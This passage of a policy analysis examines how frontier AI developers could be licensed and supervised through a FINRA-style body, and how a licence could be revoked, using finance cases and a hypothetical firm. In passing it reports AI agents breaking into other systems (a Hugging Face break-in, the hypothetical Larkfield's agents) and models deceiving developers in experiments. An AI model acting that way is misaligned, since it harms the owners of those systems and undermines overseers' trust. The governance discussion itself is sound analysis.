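Membership would be compulsory for any company with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold used in California and New York. Only a few models on the market exceed it. The supervising agency would update the threshold, because members would have an interest in setting it in their own favour. The agency could also designate companies as members if they had organised themselves to stay below the threshold. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would not get a vote. The agency would directly supervise companies deploying open-weight models.

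A board would govern the body. In April, Thomas wanted to give each member a seat, but in the July version members would elect the industry governors, so that no single company could easily push through rules that favour it. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, and the agency could veto the choice.

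The governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas wants these protections because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. The private board is meant to provide the independence that those agencies have lost.

The body's staff would draft rules, which the board and then the agency would have to approve. If the agency asked for a rule on a subject and the body did not respond adequately by the deadline, the agency could write one itself. The April version was faster because it let minor changes, such as new test benchmarks, take effect immediately, though the agency could suspend them. In July, Thomas concluded that the agency had to approve every new rule before it took effect, because the private nondelegation doctrine forbids a private body from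 making binding rules alone. This is legally safer, but it gives up some of the speed that was a main reason for using a private body.

Examiners would check a developer's work from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Different people would design the safety tests, which a model would have to pass before the developer could deploy it, even internally. The rule could therefore have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The EU AI Act probably doesn't cover that model.

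The staff who sign off these tests at each company might also need a personal licence from the body. This licence would be easier to revoke than the company's right to operate.

If a developer disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on how to fix the fault, and formal hearings would be rare. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring. The agency would focus on major violations that might require a large fine or the suspension of a released model. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court.

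### What a developer would lose by refusing

The April article goes further, proposing that a developer that released a model in breach of the rules could have the model temporarily suspended, be fined or, "in extreme cases", be barred from operating. Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set level on a test for biological risk. The developer would have to submit further tests before release. If it released the model without them, the body could suspend the model and fine the developer. If the body did nothing, the agency could go to court to stop the model.

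The July article no longer mentions a bar on the company. It criticises the other proposals for not explaining who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

| Proposal | Must developers take part? | What a developer loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Yes | Use of the model, money or, in extreme cases, the right to operate |
| Walker, for Google, June | Audits are voluntary | No sanction described |
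| Hassabis, July | Not at first | Nothing at first, but later the right to distribute the model in the US |
| Bessent's plan, July | Not known | Not known |
| Thomas, July | Yes | Use of the model or a large fine, both imposed by the agency |
| White House accord, September | No | No penalty |

In the second stage of Hassabis's plan, testing would become compulsory, and a developer that refused it could not sell that model in the United States. This would be a strong sanction, but the developer would remain in business and could submit its next model, so it is closer to a drug regulator's refusal to approve a product than to expulsion. The developer could also still use the model internally, because the ban would cover only distribution.

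The body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it discovered major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). A slowdown would be hard to arrange while participation was voluntary, since one developer could keep going and gain a lead.

The plan's weakness is that nobody knows when, or whether, its second stage would begin. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understands the practical case for starting with voluntary participation but wants a precise timetable for making the system mandatory. Until it is mandatory, developers have less reason to take part if they have more to hide. Dario Amodei's proposal for a federal agency avoids this problem because the agency could block a release from its first day, as Axios notes.

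### Is FINRA itself constitutional?

One constitutional objection would rule out any version of the idea. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free markets, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA itself violates the Constitution. FINRA's staff examine firms, enforce federal law and write rules. Morgan considers these executive powers, which only properly appointed officials may exercise. The president normally appoints such officials with the Senate's consent, though Congress can allow a simpler procedure for lower-ranking ones. Nobody at FINRA was appointed either way, so Morgan thinks a copy for AI would be unconstitutional too.

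The courts have not accepted the foundation's argument. Judge Walker expressed similar doubts in the Alpine case, but no other judge joined his opinion, and Judge Howell later ruled for FINRA. The foundation has since made the same argument in another case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, so the question remains open.

An AI body might be easier to challenge in court than FINRA. Thomas values a private board partly because the president cannot remove its members. Morgan argues that people who exercise this kind of power must answer to the president. A court that agreed with Morgan would therefore object to the feature meant to keep politics out of AI safety. Congress could let the president appoint and dismiss the governors, but the body would then be little more independent than an ordinary agency.

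Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, is more sympathetic. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a paper in which he accepts that the government has too little expertise and that its procedures are too slow for AI. Other countries may also trust an independent evaluator more than an American agency. Frazier considers these points a serious argument for giving private experts substantial authority. He calls the argument incomplete, however, because earlier attempts at audited self-regulation have repeatedly failed in similar ways and run into constitutional barriers.

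### Could the body expel a developer before the government reviewed the case?

If the law made membership compulsory, the AI body probably could not expel a developer before the agency overseeing it had reviewed the decision. In Alpine's case, the appeals court held that FINRA likely may not expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the merits, because expulsion shuts the firm out of its industry. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that had to belong to an AI body to operate. The bar in Thomas's April article would therefore have to wait for the agency's review, or the agency would have to impose it. The July division of work fits the ruling better because it leaves the most severe sanctions to the agency.

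The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, reaches much the same conclusion. It would let private bodies set standards, run tests and recommend corrections. A federal agency would have to make any decision to suspend a model or exclude a developer, or review it promptly and independently before it took effect.

The Alpine ruling is preliminary and comes from one appeals court, so another court could disagree. Alpine won its injunction partly because expulsion would have put it out of business before the SEC reached its case. A company that makes only frontier models could make the same argument. Google, which could keep running its search engine, might find it harder to get an emergency order, even if its expulsion were just as unlawful.

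The ruling would matter much less during a voluntary stage like the one Hassabis proposes. The body could then expel a developer immediately, because expulsion might hurt the developer's reputation but would not stop it from releasing its models.

Alpine does not settle whether an agency would have to review the body's refusal to approve a single model before that refusal took effect. If developers needed approval before release, a refusal would keep the model off the market. The developer could still sell its older models, so the harm would be smaller than that of expulsion, but it would grow with every month of delay. The Cato Institute suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for the agency's review and decide whether a developer may release the model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

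Deadlines would also help the public. A delay as long as Alpine's would be alarming if a developer had released a dangerous model. But the ruling restrains only the private body, so a government agency with its own enforcement powers could suspend the model the same day, much as the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 in an evening, and decide on expulsion later.

### A dozen members instead of 3,000

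FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen. He accepts that each would have unusual political influence, but thinks the public and the agency could watch so few developers closely, whereas Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. He is also less worried that large companies would write rules to keep out small ones, because compliance would add little to the billions of dollars it already costs to train a frontier model.

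The proposal deals well with detecting misconduct but less well with punishing it. If a body with 12 members expelled them at the rate FINRA expelled firms from 2016 to 2019, it would expel one about every 10 to 40 years. Many of the firms FINRA expels are small, like Reid & Rudiger, whereas every member of the AI body would be a large company with important customers. The body would therefore be in much the same position as US supervisors were with TD Bank.

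FINRA's record with large firms is disputed. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA labelled no firm as "restricted" in the first year it could use that warning for high-risk brokers. SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label, but it has some interest in finding fault because it advises law firms that litigate over securities.

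Thomas expects the members to want their rivals examined, since a strict rule burdens some developers more than others. They may, but a dozen companies that deal with one another for years could also become lenient with each other. The independent governors would then have to insist on enforcement.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that the board's make-up is enough protection. They compare a body funded by developers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers whose debt they rated. They also report concerns that independent governors can develop conflicts of interest and drift from the public's priorities.

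FINRA itself may be about to weaken this safeguard. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), it has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on its board, which would reverse a rule that followed a 1996 enforcement case against its predecessor.

The two plans use different funding arrangements to protect the body. Thomas would put a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its contribution. Nguyen and colleagues want money from outside the industry to pay for writing the safety standards, and they want public-interest institutions to run the tests. Developers could pay for shared testing tools. They would also have to sign multi-year agreements tying their funding to access to their models, including internal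 ones, so that no developer could quietly withdraw.

### Who should have the final say?

Bessent's plan would reportedly put the SEC in charge. The SEC has supervised self-regulatory organisations since 1934, but Thomas notes that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is a serious problem if the SEC must review each expulsion on the merits, because it would have to rely on the private body's account of the danger even more than it relies on FINRA's record in a broker's case.

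Thomas would build the supervising agency around the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The centre has the relevant expertise but has been unstable. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and people in the field believed it had lost influence in disputes within the administration, according to Kahn. The centre would also remain in the Commerce Department, which issued the Fable 5 order, so developers might question its impartiality.

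The Cato Institute would have separate private bodies test for different risks, instead of a single regulator. One would test for cyber risks under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. The Commerce Department's centre would set the thresholds and minimum tests for every body. The supervising agencies would know their subjects better than the SEC does. But Congress would have to decide whether one failed test was enough to keep a model off the market, and Cato acknowledges that developers might look for the most lenient body.

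Even an expert agency could struggle to justify an expulsion based on test results. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models yet and that models change between tests. They would certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single test score. Some findings would also be secret, because a description of what a model can do might help an enemy. Nguyen and colleagues propose separate levels of disclosure for the public, the developer and officials with clearance. A developer appealing its expulsion would need to see enough of the evidence to answer it, and some of that evidence might be classified.

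### How much can a government leave to the industry?

The history of securities regulation suggests that the agency's role would grow. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then head of the SEC, wanted exchanges to take the lead in regulation while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". By 1975 Congress had seen enough failures that it gave the SEC more power over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. The Cato Institute considers some of the added oversight justified but warns that government control over an AI body could grow in the same way, until the private regulator was as slow as the agency it was supposed to improve on.

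Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, starts from the opposite political position but also argues, in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework* (2026), that such a body could only ever be one part of AI regulation. He fears a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

*Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge federal agencies, so self-regulatory organisations will become a main tool of US AI governance in the near term. These organisations may well be useful for writing tests and inspecting developers. But after Alpine, a private body probably cannot complete an expulsion without the backing of a government agency, so Congress would still have to create an agency that can judge a frontier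 developer and is willing to exclude it.

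## Which conditions for revocation hold for AI developers

To end a firm's business, financial supervisors rely on others as well as on their legal power. Other firms stop dealing with it, a guarantee fund or insurer protects small depositors, and a liquidator takes over the accounts. A law that licensed frontier AI developers would not by itself create similar arrangements.

| Case | Who decided | Grounds | What stopped | Customers or investors | Correcting a mistake |
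|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versobank | ECB, on Estonia's proposal | Weak money-laundering controls, an ignored order | All banking | Bank went into liquidation the next day | Lost at two levels of court |
| Trasta Komercbanka | ECB, on Latvia's proposal | Too little capital, weak controls | All banking | Bank went into liquidation within two weeks | Lost after nine years |
| ABLV Bank | ECB and Latvian supervisor | Too little cash after a US notice | Payments, then all banking | Small depositors paid quickly, others still waiting | Lost in 2025 |
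| TD Bank | OCC | Weak money-laundering controls | Growth | Kept their accounts | Cap ends when the bank complies |
| Luxalpha | CSSF | Breach of fund rules | The fund's payments and investing | Waiting for lawsuits | Nobody appealed |
| Alpine Securities | FINRA | Taking customers' money and securities | Nothing yet | Still exposed to the firm | Expulsion waits for the SEC |
| Gateway | SEC | Missing reports | Trading in its shares | Shareholders lost their market | Company may register again |
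| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Secretary | Risk of foreign military use | Two models, for 18 days | Used other models | No formal hearing, order lifted after talks |
| EU AI Act (no withdrawal yet) | European Commission | Breach of duties or systemic risk | One model in the EU | No guaranteed time to switch | EU courts |

No AI developer has lost the right to operate, so finance supplies most of the evidence on whether such a sanction would work.

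### Would suppliers refuse to serve a barred developer?

A bank needs other banks to move money, and a broker needs exchanges and clearing agencies. These firms sometimes cut off a bank or broker under suspicion before anyone orders them to, which is how ABLV lost its access to dollars. Carpenter and Ezell point out that health insurers have a similar effect in medicine, because they pay only for recognised providers and listed products.

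Frontier developers need large data centres to train a model and run it for millions of people, and many rent them from cloud providers. A provider could stop a barred developer within hours by closing its account. If chip makers stopped selling to the developer, the effect would be slower, because chips it has already installed keep working for years.

App stores matter less because, if they removed a developer's app, people could still open the model in a browser, and business customers usually connect their own software to it directly. Congress has used app stores and hosting companies to restrict a product before. A 2024 law made them liable for fines if they kept distributing or hosting TikTok after its Chinese owner missed a deadline to sell it, though President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement.

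US law does not yet generally require cloud providers or chip makers to check whether a developer is fit to operate. The existing rules and proposals mostly aim to keep American computing power from China. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as not finalised. Under the Cloud Security Act, a bill two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, requires buyers to screen their customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

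A much stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule should stop companies from avoiding chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading the work over several sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

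Congress could copy this method, which puts a data centre's own supplies at risk if it serves the wrong customer. A licensing law would be simpler to follow in one respect, because a cloud provider could look up a developer in a public list of licence holders, like the one the Basel principles recommend for banks. The export rule makes the provider trace the customer's ultimate parent company. Resellers would remain a weak point. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed International, a Singapore data-centre company, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

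Thomas has outlined such a duty for foreign models. Cloud hosts, resellers and companies that build products on a foreign model could not offer the model in the United States until his proposed self-regulatory body had certified it. He expects this to limit use by businesses more effectively than use by individuals, who can get round a block. He also thinks businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

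If a law required it, suppliers could probably cut off a developer's training and large-scale service, as banks cut off ABLV. Some of the largest developers are their own suppliers, though. Google designs AI chips and runs its own data centres, so one part of the company would have to cut off another. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and would lose money if it closed Anthropic's account. But a cloud provider that defied the law would risk a much larger business than its stake in one developer, and an inspector can easily find a frontier data centre.

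### Copied and open weights

Revocation could not recall weights that a developer had already published.

Open models from other companies also limit what a regulator gains by shutting down a developer that keeps its weights secret. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October it put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The UK's AI safety institute had estimated a cyber gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The article adds that users can remove an open model's guardrails.

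The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July, five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and beat Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so the results probably overstate how well its model compares. Even so, if the US government had closed Anthropic altogether that June, a partial substitute that US regulators did not supervise would have appeared the next month.

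Open models can already do some of the work that worries regulators. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. They succeeded for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Supporters of licensing can defend revocation even if it only delays a capability. Closing Versobank did not end money laundering either. A delay of several months gives software companies time to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and it is more useful if the strongest models are also the most dangerous. If open developers train partly on the answers of closed models, stopping a leading developer might slow them too. But the delay gets shorter as open developers catch up with the leading ones, and a regulator would have to decide whether a few months justify closing a company.

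Thomas proposes letting American companies use an open-weight model only if it is on a registry of models that have passed publicly funded safety tests. A company would also have to attest, under threat of a penalty, that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. This could keep a barred developer's open models out of most American businesses, though not off private computers.

### Use inside the company

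A ban on sales could leave a frontier developer's most capable systems running, because the developer can still use them for its own research and programming. A ban on taking deposits restricts a bank more, since the bank would then have little use for its vault.

This already matters for unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Some staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The break-in at Hugging Face in July had already shown this, because most of the OpenAI agents involved ran on an unreleased model.

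Existing laws are weakest on internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that frontier rules concentrate on models released to outside users, where deployment is easier to see. It identifies three gaps: it is often unclear whether the rules cover internal systems, compliance checks capture one moment while the systems keep changing, and regulators know far less than developers about what exists. According to the California Assembly, the state's legislature dropped from SB 53 a requirement that developers publish their assessments of the risks from internal use.

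A barred developer would lose its revenue, and because computing power is expensive, it could not carry on for long without patient investors. Some investors might keep funding it if they expected it to regain its licence or thought its internal models could earn money in another way. A revocation that covered only sales could therefore let the riskiest work continue with fewer outsiders watching.

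The licence would have to cover training and internal use as well as the public service. A cloud provider could stop all three by cutting off a developer that rents its computing power. But if the developer owns the data centre, inspectors could tell from the electricity use only that the chips were busy, not which model they were running. To find that out, they would need access to the company's systems, and probably staff on site.

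### Moving abroad and starting again

A model is also easier to move than a bank. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive.

US export law has recently become looser on model weights and stricter on chips. The November rule formally deleted a January 2025 control on exporting certain model weights, which the government had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The same rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to Morrison Foerster, it exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the US, which only have to accept some reporting requirements. A barred American developer might therefore still be able to equip a data centre in Malaysia. Congress could close this gap by making the exemption depend on the developer's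 licence.

The Commerce Department could also send a barred developer an "is informed" letter, as it did to Anthropic, and require a licence before the weights left the country. This would work only if the letter arrived before a copy of the weights had been sent abroad. Google and Thomas favour reciprocity as a longer-run arrangement, in which each country tests its own companies' models and recognises the others' approvals. A developer that lost its licence at home would then lose access to the other countries' markets too. But a country that wanted the developer's engineers and investment would have a reason to stay outside the arrangement.

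Staff can also move to another developer. When FINRA expels a firm, it can separately bar the people responsible, but no authority can bar an AI engineer from the industry. Researchers who take no files with them still know how to train the next model, and California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a rival.

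The chance that a barred developer's staff would regroup at a new company is a limited obstacle to revocation. The new company would need a great deal of money and computing power to reach the frontier, and it would need a licence before it got there. The licensing authority could check its managers' records, as bank supervisors do, and refuse people who had hidden dangers at their last company. Most of the barred developer's staff would have done nothing wrong, and safety would benefit if they moved to a company with stronger controls.

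### How easily could customers switch?

The Fable 5 shutdown is the closest thing to a test of what customers would lose if an AI developer's licence were revoked. It probably understates that loss, because Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The harm that revoking a developer's licence would do to a customer depends on how the customer uses the model. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can switch to another in minutes. A company that has built the model into its software would have to rewrite its instructions for a new model, repeat its tests and perhaps get approval from its own regulator. If the company paid the developer to train a custom version on its data, it may be unable to take that version with it, because it runs only on the developer's servers.

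Epoch AI's figures are more encouraging about whether customers could find a substitute. If open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months, a customer that loses the best closed model can switch to one about as good as the best available four months earlier. Rivals might at first lack the computing power to serve millions of new users, but they could rent the data centres that the developer no longer needed after losing its licence.

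Deposit insurance has no close equivalent because customers do not keep their savings with a developer. They may have paid in advance, and a bond or an industry fund could refund them. But while repaying a depositor's €100,000 makes up the whole loss, a hospital that gets its subscription fee back still has to replace the software. Business customers most need time to do that, and a law could provide it by requiring that the model keep running for a fixed period under someone else's control.

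Sceptics' best argument is that a dangerous model cannot be wound down gradually like a bank. A receiver can collect a closed bank's loans for years because the loans are not dangerous. But a regulator that closes a developer because its main model helps people build weapons cannot let customers use that model for another three months. Those customers would get no transition period, and their only protection would be a substitute arranged beforehand. A transition period is suitable if the developer lied to inspectors or neglected its security, as long as someone else can make the model safe to run.

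### Who would hold the weights?

A receiver takes over a bank's loans, and a depositary holds a fund's securities. An AI developer's corresponding asset is its model weights, which are harder to safeguard because a thief can copy them without removing the original.

| Holder | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, under supervision | Its engineers know how to run and protect the model | It may copy or use the weights secretly |
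| The cloud provider | It often stores them already | It may be an investor or a competitor |
| A government agency | It answers to the public and can protect secrets | It may use the model for its own purposes |
| A rival developer | It can keep serving customers | It gains market power and a dangerous model |
| Nobody, after deletion | Nobody can steal or misuse them | A court cannot restore them |

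Naming a custodian is not enough, as Luxalpha's investors learned. A custodian of model weights would need to control every working copy, including backups and copies at other data centres, and inspectors would have to check that it did before anything went wrong.

The most practical arrangement is probably for the cloud provider to keep the weights where they are, while a court-appointed receiver controls access to them. The receiver could hire some of the developer's engineers to run the service. If the developer owns its data centres, the receiver would have to take over the site. Anthropic's dispute with the US military over surveillance and autonomous weapons is a good reason not to give the government the weights, except perhaps to store them sealed.

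If the law requires model weights to be deleted, as ControlAI proposes, deletion should wait until the developer has lost its last appeal. Carpenter and Ezell note that an abandoned drug can sit on a shelf without much risk, whereas others may steal an abandoned model or use it unsafely. Trasta Komercbanka's case lasted nine years, and keeping weights that long would be risky, so the law would need to set a short deadline for the court to rule.

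### Is the threat believable against a few large firms?

The United States has only five to ten frontier developers, so closing one would remove at least a tenth of the industry. US supervisors capped TD Bank's US assets instead of starting proceedings to close it, even though the country has thousands of other banks.

Some of the reasons for sparing TD do not apply to AI developers, since closing one would not start a bank run. The closure could still cause losses for others, especially data-centre owners that had borrowed on the basis of their contracts with the developer.

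A government that closed an AI developer by revoking its licence would give up research capacity while Chinese companies were a few months behind, and it might itself depend on the developer's models. People who doubt that a government would carry out this threat can reasonably expect officials to delay.

The threat of revocation may be more believable against a company like Google, which has other businesses to fall back on, than against one that makes only AI models.

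A supervisor could make the threat of revocation more believable by adding a step like TD's asset cap. It could bar a developer from training with more computing power than its last large run used until the developer had fixed its faults, and cloud providers could help enforce the limit. Customers would keep their service, but the developer would fall behind its rivals. The cap would weaken over time because better algorithms achieve more with the same computing power, so the supervisor might have to lower it each year, as the OCC can with TD's cap.

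Such steps would deal with most breaches, but not with a developer that preferred to stay capped and kept hiding dangers from inspectors. The supervisor would then face the same choice as before, though a record of ignored orders would make revocation easier to defend.

### What would count as proof?

The SEC can revoke the registration of a company's shares when the company fails to file a report, which is simple to prove. The nearest equivalent in AI is a duty to report serious incidents, but the EU's version depends on a definition that lawyers dispute. A regulator can hardly revoke a licence over a missing report if it is unclear whether the developer had to file one. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software. OpenAI has also not said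 whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

California's lawmakers made some breaches harder to prove when they amended SB 53. According to the California Assembly, certain kinds of incident are now reportable only if they cause actual harm, and false statements are excused if the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. These changes protect honest developers, but they also mean that the state cannot prove such breaches with a near miss or a wrong statement alone. CSIS found that countries and US states still disagree on key definitions and on what their rules should cover, so a developer could lose its licence in one place for conduct that is lawful in another.

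Safety tests give less certain evidence than a bank's accounts. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to stress tests for banks. Both examine dangers that people have already imagined. The stress tests banks went through before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that researchers also disagree about whether models that deceive their developers in experiments would do so in ordinary use. A passed test is therefore weak proof of safety, but a failed one is better evidence of danger, particularly if an independent laboratory can repeat the result.

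Someone also has to check that companies carry out the required tests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A new AI regulator with fewer staff than the FDA would probably do worse at first.

Misconduct such as lying to inspectors would be easier to prove, because it leaves documents and dates. But a careful, unlucky developer could release a catastrophic model without any misconduct, while a sloppy one could lose its licence even though its models were harmless. This is a reason to give the regulator a separate power to halt a dangerous model immediately, on less evidence and for a short time, but not to let it close a company before it has proof of misconduct.

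### A revocation from notice to wind-down

Suppose Congress has passed a law that requires a licence to train, use or sell frontier models, and has created a federal agency to enforce it. Larkfield, an imaginary company listed on a US stock exchange, rents its data centres from two cloud providers. It sells one main model and uses a stronger one only internally. Two years ago it published the weights of an older model.

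Larkfield's agents broke into other companies' systems twice, and its managers hid this from the agency. The agency then ordered the company to secure its internal model. Six months later, inspectors found that it had not. The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Day | Step | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agency sends notice of revocation with its evidence, and an emergency order | The internal model | Sales and other training |
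| 15 | A judge extends the emergency order and adds a limit on training | New large training runs | Sales of the main model |
| 45 | The agency hears Larkfield and revokes its licence; a receiver takes over | All training, new releases and sales to new customers | Service to existing customers |
| 135 | The transition period ends | The main model | Refunds and Larkfield's lawsuit |
| 225 | A court upholds the revocation | Any prospect of reopening | Sale, storage or deletion of the weights |

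The emergency order covers only the internal model because the agency has found an urgent danger only there. The order lasts ten business days, like an SEC trading halt, unless a judge extends it. The agency also tells the two cloud providers to preserve every copy of the weights and record who opens them, since Larkfield now has a reason to move a copy abroad.

News of the notice would start to damage Larkfield before the agency had heard the company's reply. Large customers would look for other suppliers, and engineers would consider other jobs. ABLV lost its business in a similar way, but Larkfield would have longer to respond because its customers have no deposits to withdraw. If Larkfield fixed its faults and replaced the managers who lied, the agency could still settle for a cap on training.

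A federal agency makes the decision on day 45, so the Alpine ruling's limit on private bodies does not apply. The cloud providers now refuse any training job from the company and answer to the receiver. Existing customers have 90 days to move, and the receiver must help them export their data and stored conversations. Their fees may cover the cost of running the model, which is an advantage over a failed bank. The receiver might still need a reserve fund if too many customers leave early.

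The agency has to decide by then whether the main model is safe enough to keep running during the transition. If inspectors find that it has the same faults as the internal model, the service stops on day 45, and customers get refunds but no time to switch.

Larkfield's shares could keep trading during all this, probably at a very low price. If the SEC revoked their registration because the company had stopped filing reports, brokers would have to stop trading them, but that wouldn't stop any model from running. Larkfield's creditors would rank ahead of its shareholders, as they did at Luxalpha.

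The law gives the court 180 days from the revocation to rule. If Larkfield wins, it can get its weights back in working order, which is more than a liquidated bank could recover. It would still have to rehire its engineers and win back customers who had left three months earlier. If it loses, the receiver can sell the main model to a licensed developer, provided the agency approves the buyer and competition officials do not object. The internal model goes into sealed storage, or the receiver deletes it. Anyone can still download the older model from the internet.
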